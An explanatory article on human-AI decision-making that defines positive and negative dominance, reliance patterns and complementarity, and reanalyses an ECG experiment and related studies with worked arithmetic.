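# Positive dominance, negative dominance and automation bias in human-AI team performance

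## How a person decides with advice from an AI

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor may use software that reads scans, and an auditor may use software that assesses a company's internal controls. This arrangement is common, and its well-known weakness is that people frequently ignore accurate advice and rely too much on inaccurate advice (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AI advice*).

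AI advice can lead a person to change a wrong decision to a right one, which researchers call positive dominance, or a right decision to a wrong one, which they call negative dominance. Two human tendencies affect how often these changes happen. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice, and algorithm aversion leads them to prefer human judgment even when an algorithm does better. Whether a team of one person and one AI outperforms both the person and the AI working alone depends on the combined effect of these changes over many decisions.

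### A heart trace in three steps

Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists at the University Hospital of Siena to read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. Readers in one of the two groups saw each ECG with a short case description and typed in a diagnosis. The questionnaire recorded this answer before showing the AI's diagnosis, and the reader could then keep the answer or revise it. Next, the reader saw a written explanation of the AI's diagnosis and could revise once more. The AI was simulated and gave the right diagnosis in 70% of cases. A cardiologist had written the explanations, but the readers believed that a machine had produced them. The advice was right in all of the first five cases, so that readers would not start out distrusting it.

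The person first makes an *initial decision*, then sees the AI's advice, and then makes a *final decision*, which counts as the team's answer. Researchers call this sequence the Judge-Advisor System, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes as a classic framework. In that paper's experiment, participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice. These ratings can reveal an effect of the advice even when the answer stays the same.

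### The eight reliance patterns

Each of the three steps can be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues call these reliance patterns in *Under what influence* and write each one as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order initial decision, advice, final decision. In pattern 011, for instance, the cardiologist first misreads the trace, the AI gives the right diagnosis, and the cardiologist's final diagnosis is right. The last column of the table gives invented counts for 100 heart traces, for use in the calculations.

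| Pattern | Initial, advice, final | What happens | Name in Campagner and colleagues | Invented count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong, wrong, wrong | Person and AI are both wrong, and the final answer is wrong | Detrimental reliance | 14 |
| 001 | wrong, wrong, right | Both are wrong, yet the person arrives at the right answer | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| 010 | wrong, right, wrong | The person stays wrong despite right advice | Detrimental self-reliance | 11 |
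| 011 | wrong, right, right | The person corrects a mistake after right advice | Beneficial over-reliance | 14 |
| 100 | right, wrong, wrong | The person gives up a right answer after wrong advice | Detrimental over-reliance | 5 |
| 101 | right, wrong, right | The person keeps a right answer against wrong advice | Beneficial self-reliance | 10 |
| 110 | right, right, wrong | Both are right, yet the person switches to a wrong answer | Detrimental under-reliance | 1 |
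| 111 | right, right, right | Both are right, and the answer stands | Beneficial reliance | 44 |

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) uses "over-reliance" to mean trusting the machine against one's own judgment, whether or not the machine is right. When the machine's advice leads a person to correct a mistake, that therefore counts as "beneficial over-reliance". The digits are less likely to mislead readers than these names.

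Patterns 001 and 110 look odd because the person abandons an answer that the AI has just supported. Campagner and colleagues link them to an extreme aversion to algorithms, but the person could also have changed their answer after a second look at the heart trace. The scheme also assumes that a question has only two possible answers, but a heart trace allows many diagnoses. A reader who swaps one wrong diagnosis for another stays in pattern 000.

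Three accuracies follow from the table. Let p(011) stand for the share of all cases that follow pattern 011, and likewise for the other patterns. The person alone is right wherever the first digit is 1, the AI alone wherever the second digit is 1, and the team wherever the third digit is 1:

- Accuracy of the person alone = p(100) + p(101) + p(110) + p(111)
- Accuracy of the AI alone = p(010) + p(011) + p(110) + p(111)
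- Accuracy of the team = p(001) + p(011) + p(101) + p(111)

With the invented counts, the person alone is right on 5 + 10 + 1 + 44 = 60 traces, the AI on 11 + 14 + 1 + 44 = 70, and the team on 1 + 14 + 10 + 44 = 69.

### Human-first and AI-first protocols

All of this counting requires a record of the initial decision. A *human-first protocol* provides one because the person commits to an answer before seeing the advice. In an *AI-first protocol*, the person sees the advice together with the case and then answers. Of the 44 readers in Siena, 21 worked human-first and 23 AI-first. *Thinking Twice* (2026), which is about brain teasers solved with generative AI, calls human-first assistance "sequential" and AI-first assistance "concurrent".

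An AI-first protocol records no initial decision, so the first digit is missing and the eight patterns merge into four pairs. For example, cases with right advice and a right final decision could be either 011 or 111. The invented example has 58 of these. The person corrected a mistake in 14 and was right from the start in the other 44, but an AI-first record would not distinguish them. Another 19 cases have wrong advice and a wrong final decision, and the person started out right in only 5 of them. For this reason, Campagner and colleagues regard measures that ignore the initial decision as measures of agreement, which cannot establish that the AI influenced anyone. An experimenter can still compare an AI-first group with people who had no help. That comparison gives the net effect of the advice, but not the separate numbers of corrections and new mistakes.

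However, asking for an initial decision has a drawback, because it changes how people treat the advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. An AI-first group saw the AI's output alongside the image, while a human-first group recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the human-first group. Most of that agreement was on findings that were plainly absent. The gap was wider for findings the AI flagged as present, which the AI-first group also reported 71% of the time and the human-first group 65%.

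Fogliato and colleagues were surprised by how seldom the human-first radiologists changed their provisional answers. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and those 70 were about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. Their reluctance to revise helped in some cases and hurt in others. On the findings where experts disagree least, they were right somewhat more often than the other radiologists when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and somewhat less often when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few participants these differences are uncertain, and overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 90% and 91%.

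The order mattered far more in Siena. Cabitza and colleagues found that novice readers diagnosed 45% of the traces correctly without help. With advice but no explanation, novices diagnosed 63% correctly under the human-first protocol and 83% under the AI-first protocol. Under the same conditions, expert readers scored 66% unaided, 68% human-first and 82% AI-first. Only the human-first group gave unaided answers, so the comparison relies on the random split having produced two equally able groups. Cabitza and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that physicians hold on to a diagnosis once they have committed to it.

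They nevertheless recommend human-first protocols when a hospital starts using such a system, and at regular intervals afterwards. The doctors' initial judgments let the hospital see which decisions the AI is changing and whether its doctors are losing skill. A later comparison by Cabitza and Campagner across MRI scans, X-rays, endoscopy and ECGs found no protocol that was best in every setting.

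Counts of reliance patterns therefore describe people who made a decision before they saw the advice. Judging by the veterinary experiment, these counts probably understate how much the same advice would sway someone who saw it from the start.

### The theory of technology dominance

The word "dominance" comes from accounting research. In 1998 Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published a theory about professionals who use intelligent decision aids, software that holds expert knowledge and recommends a decision. They wanted to explain why the large professional services firms had almost abandoned these aids after promoting them a decade earlier as a way to save labour and share expertise. They used the term "technology dominance" for when a professional lets the aid lead. *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2018) describes the user as taking "a more subservient position"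 and deferring to the technology. Medical researchers who took up the theory came to prefer the term "automation bias".

Dominance requires reliance, which in this theory means that the user takes the aid's processes and output into account when forming a decision. Reliance is a matter of degree, and Arnold and Sutton tied it to four factors:

- **Task experience.** Among users with low to moderate experience, those with more of it rely on the aid less.
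- **Task complexity.** The harder the task, the more people rely on the aid.
- **Familiarity.** On complex tasks, experienced users rely more on an aid they know well.
- **Cognitive fit.** On complex tasks, experienced users also rely more on an aid that works through the problem the way an expert would.

For a beginner, only experience really matters, because a beginner has no workable way to solve the problem without the aid. An experienced user has a choice, and will take the trouble to use the aid only if the other three factors favour it.

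The theory predicts that the risk of a poor decision rises when the user has less expertise than is built into the aid, and that it is highest for the least expert users. A novice has to gather and interpret the aid's inputs, and then lacks the knowledge to tell whether its recommendation is reasonable. When user and aid are well matched in expertise, relying on the aid improves decisions. Arnold and Sutton pictured the aid in that case as an "electronic colleague" that exchanges views with an expert. They still expected that, over the long run, professionals who keep using an aid would lose the skills it replaces, and that a profession that depends on aids for long enough would stop advancing its own knowledge.

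The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, know of only one experiment that tested all four factors together. It supported three of them but could not test familiarity, because every participant reported being highly familiar with the aid. A study of more than 100,000 credit-risk assessments supported all four. In an experiment with insolvency practitioners, the aid made novices more biased while experts used it to temper their biases, which fits the theory's claims about decision quality. But Sutton and colleagues concede that recent results on the benefit to experts are more questionable. They attribute this to systems that give experts too small a part in the decision. That may be right, but it narrows the original claim to collaborative systems.

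Their extension keeps the original propositions with small changes and adds an account of causes. One change replaces cognitive fit with "cognitive congruence", the match between the aid's procedure and the one the user believes an expert would follow. Sutton and colleagues made this change because most studies had tested people who were experienced but not expert, and such people may not know the best way to approach a task. They propose that operating the system takes up effort that novices should put into the decision, and that systems which lead the user through fixed steps make this worse. Experts do better with a system that shows how it arrived at its recommendation and leaves them a real part in the work. Experts who can opt out of the work will do so over time, and those who go long enough without practice become as vulnerable as novices.

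Cabitza and colleagues (2022) used the word "dominance" much more narrowly in their heart-trace experiment. They acknowledged that technology dominance has many factors, but for practical purposes they measured it as the rate at which readers changed their decisions after seeing the AI's output. This rate, taken over 20 traces, cannot capture the slow loss of skill that worried Arnold and Sutton. It does allow for the possibility that a person who defers to the AI is right to do so, which Arnold and Sutton's image of a subservient professional leaves little room for. *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats dominance as an influence with a good and a bad component.

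## Positive and negative dominance as changes of mind

In the heart-trace experiment, Cabitza and colleagues asked whether readers who thought well of the AI's explanations were also more willing to change their diagnoses. They split each reader's rate of changed decisions by direction. *Positive dominance* is a change from a wrong initial decision to a right final one. *Negative dominance* is a change from right to wrong, "when the AI support misleads decision makers". Both terms describe single decisions, so a reader can show positive dominance on one trace and negative dominance on the next.

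This definition requires only a change from a wrong answer to a right one for positive dominance, but for negative dominance it also requires that the AI mislead the person. The difference matters for pattern 110, in which the person abandons a right answer that the AI supported. The answer got worse, but right advice can hardly have misled anyone. Campagner and colleagues resolved this in 2026 by counting every change, whether or not the person ended up agreeing with the AI. Positive dominance then covers patterns 001 and 011, and negative dominance covers 100 and 110.

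In between, Cabitza and colleagues' *AI Shall Have No Dominion* had given the two components psychological names, calling the negative one automation bias and the positive one algorithm appreciation, which is a readiness to take advice from an algorithm. The paper also proposed statistical measures and charts for both and tried them on four medical case studies.

The names are convenient, but they confuse an event with its cause. An observer can count changes of mind, but a bias is only one possible explanation for them. The names also suggest two different dispositions, when a single one can produce both kinds of change. For example, on the 100 invented heart traces introduced earlier, a reader who always adopted the AI's diagnosis would correct 25 mistakes and change 15 right answers to wrong ones. The same habit would count as appreciation in the 25 cases and as bias in the 15, and the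 two groups differ only in whether the AI was right.

### Strength and orientation

Campagner and colleagues summarise a person's changes of mind in two numbers. *Dominance strength* is the number of decisions the person changed divided by the number of recommendations the AI gave. It runs from 0, when the person never changes an answer, to 1. *Dominance orientation* is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by the total number of changes. It runs from -1 to +1 and is undefined if the person changed nothing.

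Let G stand for the share of all cases in which the person changed for the better, and L for the share in which the person changed for the worse:

- G = p(001) + p(011)
- L = p(100) + p(110)
- Strength = G + L
- Orientation = (G - L) / (G + L)

Multiplying strength by orientation cancels G + L and leaves G - L. The gain in accuracy comes to the same thing. Subtracting the person's initial accuracy from the team's, by the formulas given earlier, removes patterns 101 and 111, which are in both, and leaves p(001) + p(011) - p(100) - p(110), or G - L. Therefore:

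**Strength × orientation = accuracy of the team - accuracy of the person's initial decisions**

The invented traces include 15 changes for the better and 6 for the worse. Strength is 0.21, and orientation is 9/21, or about 0.43. Their product, 0.09, matches the rise from 60 right answers to 69.

This identity is arithmetic, so it holds whatever made the person change their mind. It is useful because the same gain can arise in very different ways. A gain of 9 points could come from 9 corrections and no new mistakes, with a strength of 0.09 and an orientation of 1. It could also come from 27 corrections and 18 new mistakes, with a strength of 0.45 and an orientation of 0.2. The difference would matter to a hospital, because in the second case 18 patients end up with a wrong diagnosis after their doctor had first got it right.

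A higher orientation does not always mean a better result. The reader who always adopts the AI's diagnosis has an orientation of only 0.25 but a strength of 0.40, so gains 10 points instead of 9.

Orientation also depends on the person's initial accuracy. If someone answers questions with two possible answers, is initially right in a share *a* of cases, and changes answers at random, each change spoils a right answer with probability *a* and corrects a wrong one with probability 1 - *a*. The expected orientation is therefore 1 - 2*a*, which is -0.2 for someone who starts at 60% and -0.8 for someone who starts at 90%. An orientation of zero would be only slightly better than chance for the first person, but for the second it would show a real ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

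A person reading a heart trace can also change one wrong diagnosis to another. The identity still holds if a researcher counts these changes in the total but treats them as neither better nor worse. If the researcher treats them as changes for the worse because they end in a wrong answer, the product will be lower than the true gain.

### The heart-trace experiment

The 44 readers were 25 residents and 19 specialists, whom the researchers invited by email to a web questionnaire. A cardiologist chose the 20 traces from an online repository that supplied the reference diagnoses and a difficulty rating. Five were simple, nine of medium difficulty and six difficult. The simulated AI gave a wrong diagnosis for six of the 20 traces.

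The explanations were short notes on features of the trace. In an example from Cabitza and colleagues' longer journal version of the paper, the AI diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the explanation listed missing P waves (the small bump before a normal heartbeat) and an irregular beat. Below the explanation, the reader could confirm the previous diagnosis, choose the AI's or enter another.

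Eight of the 20 explanations were wrong or not fully relevant to the case, four on traces of medium difficulty and four on difficult ones. Since the AI's diagnosis was wrong on only six traces, at least two correct diagnoses came with such an explanation.

Readers rated each explanation for how comprehensible, appropriate and useful it was. The three ratings were closely correlated (0.80 to 0.86), so the researchers averaged them into one score for perceived quality. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from -1 to +1, to compare this score with how often each reader changed a diagnosis.

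| Perceived explanation quality compared with | Correlation | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All changes (dominance) | 0.57 | 0.007 |
| Changes for the better (positive dominance) | 0.52 | 0.025 |
| Changes for the worse (negative dominance) | 0.39 | 0.077 |

The first two correlations are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the third is not. Cabitza and colleagues concluded that the quality of explanations influences dominance, "and especially positive dominance". They added that good explanations mostly persuade people for the better, although they can also mislead.

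The figures give little support for the word "especially". The correlations probably cover only the 21 human-first readers, since only they gave an unaided diagnosis and the p-values fit a sample of about that size. A rough calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.1 to 0.8 for the correlation with positive dominance and just below 0 to 0.7 for negative dominance, so the ranges overlap almost entirely. Readers also had few opportunities to change for the worse. Apart from rare switches away from a correct diagnosis that the AI shared, a reader could do so only on the six traces with wrong advice, and only if their first diagnosis was right. A negative dominance rate based on so few cases is noisy, which weakens any correlation with it.

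It is even less certain whether the explanations caused the changes. Human-first readers could revise their diagnosis before they saw the explanation, which cannot have caused any change they had already made. Good explanations on earlier traces might still have made them more receptive on later ones.

Expertise could also explain the correlation. Novices rated the explanations higher than experts did and changed their diagnoses more often. Novices' trust in such systems rose significantly over the session, while experts' trust did not. Across all readers, perceived explanation quality correlated weakly with trust at the start (0.27) but strongly with trust at the end (0.71). This pattern is equally compatible with the explanations increasing readers' trust and with readers who had come to like the AI rating everything about it more highly.

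Cabitza and colleagues also compared right explanations with faulty ones. Readers changed their diagnoses somewhat more often when the explanation was right, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.126), and they rated the two kinds about equally. All the faulty explanations belonged to medium or difficult traces, so the comparison partly reflects difficulty. The similar ratings matter more, because if readers cannot tell a faulty explanation from a sound one, a convincing explanation can lead them into a mistake. The researchers call this problem the white-box paradox.

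The researchers described the study as exploratory and its 20 cases as a small sample. They also noted that the readers knew no patient could be harmed. Doctors might defend their first diagnosis more firmly, or check the AI's more carefully, if a real patient were at risk.

### The 2026 reanalysis

Campagner and colleagues later applied strength and orientation to the 21 human-first readers. Initial accuracy was 56%, strength was 0.10 and orientation was 0.71. These values give about 8.5 corrections and 1.5 new mistakes per 100 decisions under the formulas above. The share of decisions in which readers switched to the AI's answer was also 0.10, so nearly all the changes were of this kind.

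The strength of 0.10 is low partly because the AI often confirmed what these readers already thought, which gave them no reason to change. In *Calibrating Reliance*, a separate analysis of the same experiment, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini looked only at cases in which the AI contradicted the reader, and found that readers changed their minds in 32% of them.

The published figures allow two calculations of how accurate the readers became, and the results differ:

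- **From strength and orientation.** The product is 0.10 × 0.71 = 0.071, or about 7 points. Added to 56%, this gives about 63%.
- **From the odds ratio.** Campagner and colleagues also report that the odds of a right answer were 1.61 times as high with the AI as without it. An accuracy of 56% means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 1.61 gives odds of 2.05, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 67%.

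Rounding is too small to explain a four-point gap. A more likely reason is that the readers made two decisions after the advice, one before the explanation and one after it. Campagner and colleagues also report strength and orientation for each step. The last column is the product of strength and orientation, in percentage points.

| Readers and step | Strength | Orientation | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
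| Novices, after the AI's diagnosis | 0.25 | 0.73 | 18 |
| Novices, after the explanation | 0.05 | 0.82 | 4 |
| Experts, after the AI's diagnosis | 0.06 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Experts, after the explanation | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2 |

The first and third rows agree well with the gains the researchers measured directly, which were 18 points for novices and 2 for experts.

If about half of the 21 readers were novices, which fits the overall starting accuracy of 56%, strength was about 0.15 at the first step and between 0.03 and 0.04 at the second. These average about 0.09, close to the published 0.10. The overall figure therefore looks like an average per step, and the 63% is too low because it includes only one average step, while the readers took two. On the same assumption, accuracy rose to about 66% after the diagnosis and about 69% after the explanation. The 67% from the odds ratio lies between these,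 as it would if the ratio pooled the answers from both steps. This is a reconstruction from rounded figures, but it explains the gap between 63% and 67% without assuming an error in either number.

A higher orientation also need not mean better judgment. In the step-by-step figures, novices had an orientation of 0.73 after seeing the AI's diagnosis, against 0.45 for experts. But the AI was right 70% of the time and the novices only 45%, so always following it would have helped them more often than it hurt them. On the rough assumption that readers and AI made their mistakes independently, always following the AI would have given novices an orientation of about 0.48 and experts about 0.09. Both groups did better than this baseline, and the experts exceeded theirs by more (0.36 against 0.25). By this measure, the experts were at least as good as the novices at choosing when to follow the AI.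 They had less to gain because they started out nearly as accurate as the AI.

### Changes without influence, and influence without changes

Dominance is meant to describe the AI's effect on a decision, but researchers measure it by comparing answers before and after the advice. The measured change can differ from the AI's actual effect in several ways.

A cardiologist who looks at a trace again after a minute may notice something new and change their answer, even without AI advice. Campagner and colleagues define strength as the share of "induced" changes, but none of the human-first readers took a second look without advice, so the count includes changes that would have happened anyway. A control group that answered twice with no AI in between could show how common those changes are. Suppose such a group made 4 corrections and 2 new mistakes on 100 traces like the invented ones, a net gain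 of 2. The group with advice made 15 corrections and 6 new mistakes, a net gain of 9, so 7 of those points would be due to the AI. This comparison would give the AI's average effect but not which individual changes it had caused.

The advice can also prompt the second look. If the AI disagrees and the cardiologist therefore rechecks the trace, finds the mistake and corrects it, the advice caused the change, even though the cardiologist relied on the trace rather than the AI's answer. This may be part of what Cabitza and colleagues call the "spur effect", in which people become more accurate with the help of an AI that is less accurate than they are. They observed it in two of six medical datasets. A less accurate AI can also help directly, by being right where people tend to be wrong, and a count of changes cannot distinguish these two effects.

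The heart-trace data contain some evidence that the AI's advice influenced readers. If readers had changed their minds at random, they should have moved away from the AI's answer as well as towards it, but nearly all the changes were towards it. The evidence is strongest where a reader gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, because many wrong diagnoses are possible for any trace, and a reader who looked again without help would seldom arrive at the same one.

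Advice can also change how sure a person is of an answer without changing the answer itself. Campagner and colleagues count a shift in confidence as influence but leave it out of dominance strength, which depends only on changed decisions. Such shifts seem to be common but small. Cabitza and colleagues pooled five sets of medical data and found that confidence rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale after advice. The heart-trace experiment did not record confidence, so how often the AI reassured its readers is unknown. A shift in confidence could matter as much to the patient as a changed answer, because a doctor who has become surer of a wrong diagnosis might not order the test that would have exposed it.

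Campagner and colleagues treat it as good reliance when a person who was right becomes surer after right advice, and when a person who was wrong becomes less sure after wrong advice. They count these cases in a measure separate from dominance. This seems sensible, because the team's answer stays as right or wrong as it was, so including these cases would break the link between dominance and accuracy.

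A switch away from an AI that agreed, as in pattern 110, is harder to interpret. Campagner and colleagues found this pattern mainly among the less confident participants in a study of spinal X-rays, where it brought the overall orientation slightly below zero (-0.06). They suggest that people who doubt their own answer may come to doubt the AI because it agrees with them. If so, the advice did influence them, but away from the answer it supported. The study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so ordinary second thoughts could explain the pattern equally well.

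For such cases Campagner and colleagues offer a narrower measure, *deference strength*, which counts only changes that end in agreement with the AI. This is closer to what people usually mean by being led by a machine. The identity with accuracy needs the full count, however, because accuracy also falls when a person abandons a right answer against the AI's advice. In the heart-trace data the two measures are equal to two decimal places, so the choice between them makes no practical difference there.

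Dominance strength cannot be calculated for AI-first use because no initial decision is recorded. A missing value does not mean zero influence, since the advice may have shaped every answer. The AI-first readers in Siena could revise their diagnosis after seeing the explanation, but those revisions reflect only the explanation's effect on a diagnosis that the AI had already influenced.

The identity still allows an estimate of the total effect. Before seeing any explanation, AI-first novices scored 83%, against 45% for novices without help. If the two groups were equally able, the AI's diagnosis raised accuracy by 38 points. That increase corresponds to strength times orientation, and orientation cannot exceed 1, so strength was at least 0.38. This means the AI-first novices gave a different answer from the one they would have given alone on at least 38 traces in 100. Human-first novices,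 who had to revise a diagnosis they had already written down, changed their answer on 25 in 100.

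## Teams that beat both members and teams that fall below the better one

Positive and negative dominance don't measure how well the AI would have done alone, which matters to anyone deciding whether a person and an AI should work together. The heart-trace readers, for example, improved with the AI's advice but stayed below the 70% the AI reached alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compare the team with each member working alone and define several outcomes, including these:

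- **Augmentation:** the team does better than the person alone.
- **Synergy:** the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Other researchers call this complementary team performance.
- **Negative synergy:** the team does worse than both.

A *shortfall* is any team result below the better member's result. It includes negative synergy and the more common case of a team that performs between its two members. If the AI is the better member, such a team shows both augmentation and a shortfall.

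Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, an augmentation of 14 points over people alone but 4 points below the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, a synergy of 9 points over people alone, who were more accurate than the AI on this task.

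Augmentation is a useful test where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to the AI. An organisation that is free to choose could use the better member alone, so a team less accurate than that member needs some other justification.

### Complementarity potential

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) defines a team's *complementarity potential* as how much it could improve on its better member. This equals the better member's total error, because a perfect team would make no errors.

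In their example of 25 decisions, the AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, so the potential is 13. The person is right on 8 of the 13 decisions the AI gets wrong. These 8 are the *inherent* potential, which the team can realise by choosing the person's answer over the AI's. Both members get the other 5 wrong on their own. These are the *collaborative* potential, which the team can realise only by working out an answer that neither member had. For instance, a radiologist suspects a malignant cancer and the AI finds no cancer, but the radiologist sees which regions of the scan the AI relied on and arrives at the right diagnosis, a benign tumour.

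Hemmer and colleagues then imagine a team that makes 9 mistakes, 4 fewer than the AI, and so realises 31% of the potential. The team gets right 3 of the 8 cases that only the person had right and 3 of the 5 that neither member could solve, but it gets wrong 2 cases that the AI had right. Assuming 3 new solutions is optimistic, and without them the team would beat the AI by only one decision.

A human-AI team can potentially beat both its members because the two make different mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues trace these differences to two sources. One is *information asymmetry*, where one member has information the other lacks. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while an AI may have only the scan. The other is *capability asymmetry*, where both have the same information but process it differently.

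In a test of information asymmetry, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The AI knew each house's location, size and number of rooms. About half of the participants also saw a photograph, which the AI did not have. The last row of the table shows the team's lead over the AI divided by the AI's average error.

| | Without photograph | With photograph |
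|---|---|---|
| Average error, person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Average error, AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Average error, team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Share of inherent potential realised | 34% | 45% |
| Share of total potential realised | 2% | 9% |

With the photograph, people had more to contribute, and they contributed a larger share of what they could. Only the teams with the photograph beat the AI by a statistically significant margin.

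The shares in the last row are low partly because they are measured against perfect prediction, and no one could predict every price exactly from a photograph and a few facts about the house. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more attainable benchmark, the result a rational decision-maker would achieve on the same task. A team could come close to that benchmark even if its predictions were far from perfect.

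### Two rates of reliance

How much of the inherent potential a team realises depends on what the person does when the two members disagree. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe this with two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
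- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

In the 100 invented heart traces, the person was wrong and the AI right in 25 cases (patterns 010 and 011). The person switched to the AI's answer in 14 of them, so RAIR is 14/25 = 0.56. The person was right and the AI wrong in 15 cases (patterns 100 and 101) and kept their own answer in 10, so RSR is 10/15, or about 0.67.

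Both rates leave out cases in which the AI confirms the person's answer. Schemmer and colleagues excluded these cases because, when the person keeps an answer the AI agrees with, it is impossible to tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves.

### From reliance to accuracy

Let *b* be the share of cases where both members are right, *a* the share where only the AI is right, and *h* the share where only the person is right. The person alone then has an accuracy of *b* + *h*, and the AI alone *b* + *a*. Suppose that people change nothing when they agree with the AI and never find the right answer when both are wrong. The team is then right in all of *b*, in a share RAIR of *a*, and in a share RSR of *h*:

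**Accuracy of the team = b + a × RAIR + h × RSR**

Since *b* is part of all three accuracies, it cancels when they are compared:

- Augmentation: a × RAIR is larger than h × (1 - RSR)
- Synergy: a × RAIR + h × RSR is larger than both a and h
- Shortfall: a × RAIR + h × RSR is smaller than the larger of a and h
- Negative synergy: a × RAIR + h × RSR is smaller than both a and h

Augmentation occurs when corrections outnumber new mistakes, that is, when dominance orientation is above zero, but synergy can require more than that.

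In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, both members are right on 60, only the AI on 20, only the person on 10, and neither on 10. The person alone scores 70 and the AI alone scores 80. A team that always sided with whichever member was right would score 90, the highest possible score unless the team finds correct answers that neither member found alone. The last column of the table swaps *a* and *h*, so that the person scores 80 and the AI 70.

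| What the person does | RAIR | RSR | Team score, person 70 and AI 80 | Team score, person 80 and AI 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts the AI's answer | 1 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| Never changes an answer | 0 | 1 | 70 | 80 |
| Accepts 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice | 0.9 | 0.6 | 84 | 81 |
| Accepts 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 78 | 78 |
| Accepts 30% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice | 0.3 | 0.3 | 69 | 69 |
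| Always sides with whichever member is right | 1 | 1 | 90 | 90 |

With both rates at 0.6 and the AI as the better member, the person makes 12 changes for the better and 4 for the worse. Orientation is a favorable 0.5, and the person gains 8 points. But the team still falls 2 points below the AI, because the person corrects 6 of the AI's errors and gets 8 cases wrong that the AI got right. A count of dominance includes the 12 corrections as successes but doesn't show that the AI alone would have got both those 12 cases and the other 8 right.

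The same two rates would produce synergy if the members were equally good. With 15 cases in *a* and 15 in *h*, each member alone scores 75 and the team scores 78. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as any combination of RAIR and RSR that produces synergy. By this definition, a person's reliance can be appropriate with one AI and inappropriate with another, even if the person behaves the same way with both.

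### What each error can do to a team

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. It links these errors to failing to achieve complementary performance. But a team can make both errors and still show synergy. The team that scored 84, for example, accepted wrong advice in 4 cases and rejected right advice in 2.

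How much each error can hurt the team depends on which member is better. If the person accepts all right advice, RAIR is 1 and the team's accuracy is *b* + *a* + *h* × RSR, which is at least the AI's accuracy of *b* + *a*. **Accepting wrong advice therefore cannot by itself take a team below a better AI**, though it can reduce or erase the team's gain over the AI. In the example, the team's score falls from 90 to 80 as RSR falls from 1 to 0.

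When the person is the better member, rejecting right advice likewise cannot by itself take the team's accuracy below the person's own. If the person never gives up a right answer, RSR is 1 and the team is at least as accurate as the person alone, even if the person rejects all the right advice and gains nothing from the AI.

A team falls below its better member when it always adopts the weaker member's answers. If a person who gets 80 answers right alone always follows an AI that gets 70 right, the team gets 70, because following the AI corrects 10 mistakes but adds 20 new ones. The team also gets 70 if the AI is the one that gets 80 right and the person, who gets 70 right alone, always ignores the AI's advice.

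The more right advice a person rejects, the less wrong advice they can accept if the team is to achieve synergy. When the AI is better than the person, synergy requires the person to save more cases from the AI's mistakes than they lose by rejecting its right advice, or *h* × RSR > *a* × (1 - RAIR). In the example, someone who accepts 60% of the right advice loses 8 cases, so they must keep more than 8 of the 10 right answers that the AI contradicts. Someone who accepts half or less loses at least 10, so even a perfect RSR could not produce synergy.

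In general, a team can beat an AI that is better than the person only if RAIR is above 1 - *h*/*a*, which becomes harder as the AI improves. Suppose the AI scores 95 and the person 70, with *a* = 27 and *h* = 2. The person would have to accept more than 92% of the correct advice that contradicts them. At close to that rate, they would also have to reject the AI's advice in both cases where it is wrong and they are right.

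Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive a related limit for decisions with two possible answers. A person can beat an AI that is right 80% of the time only if their final answers match the AI's in more than 60% of cases. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, they must match in more than 80%. The 80% AI makes only 20 mistakes in 100 cases, so someone who departs from it in 40 corrects at most 20 mistakes and changes at least 20 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves them no more accurate than the AI.

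### Telling right advice from wrong advice

A person who follows advice more often does not necessarily follow it more wisely. Suppose someone adopts a share *q* of all advice that contradicts them, whether or not it is right. RAIR is then *q* and RSR is 1 - *q*, so the two rates add up to 1. Putting these into the formula gives:

Accuracy of the team = accuracy of the person + q × (accuracy of the AI - accuracy of the person)

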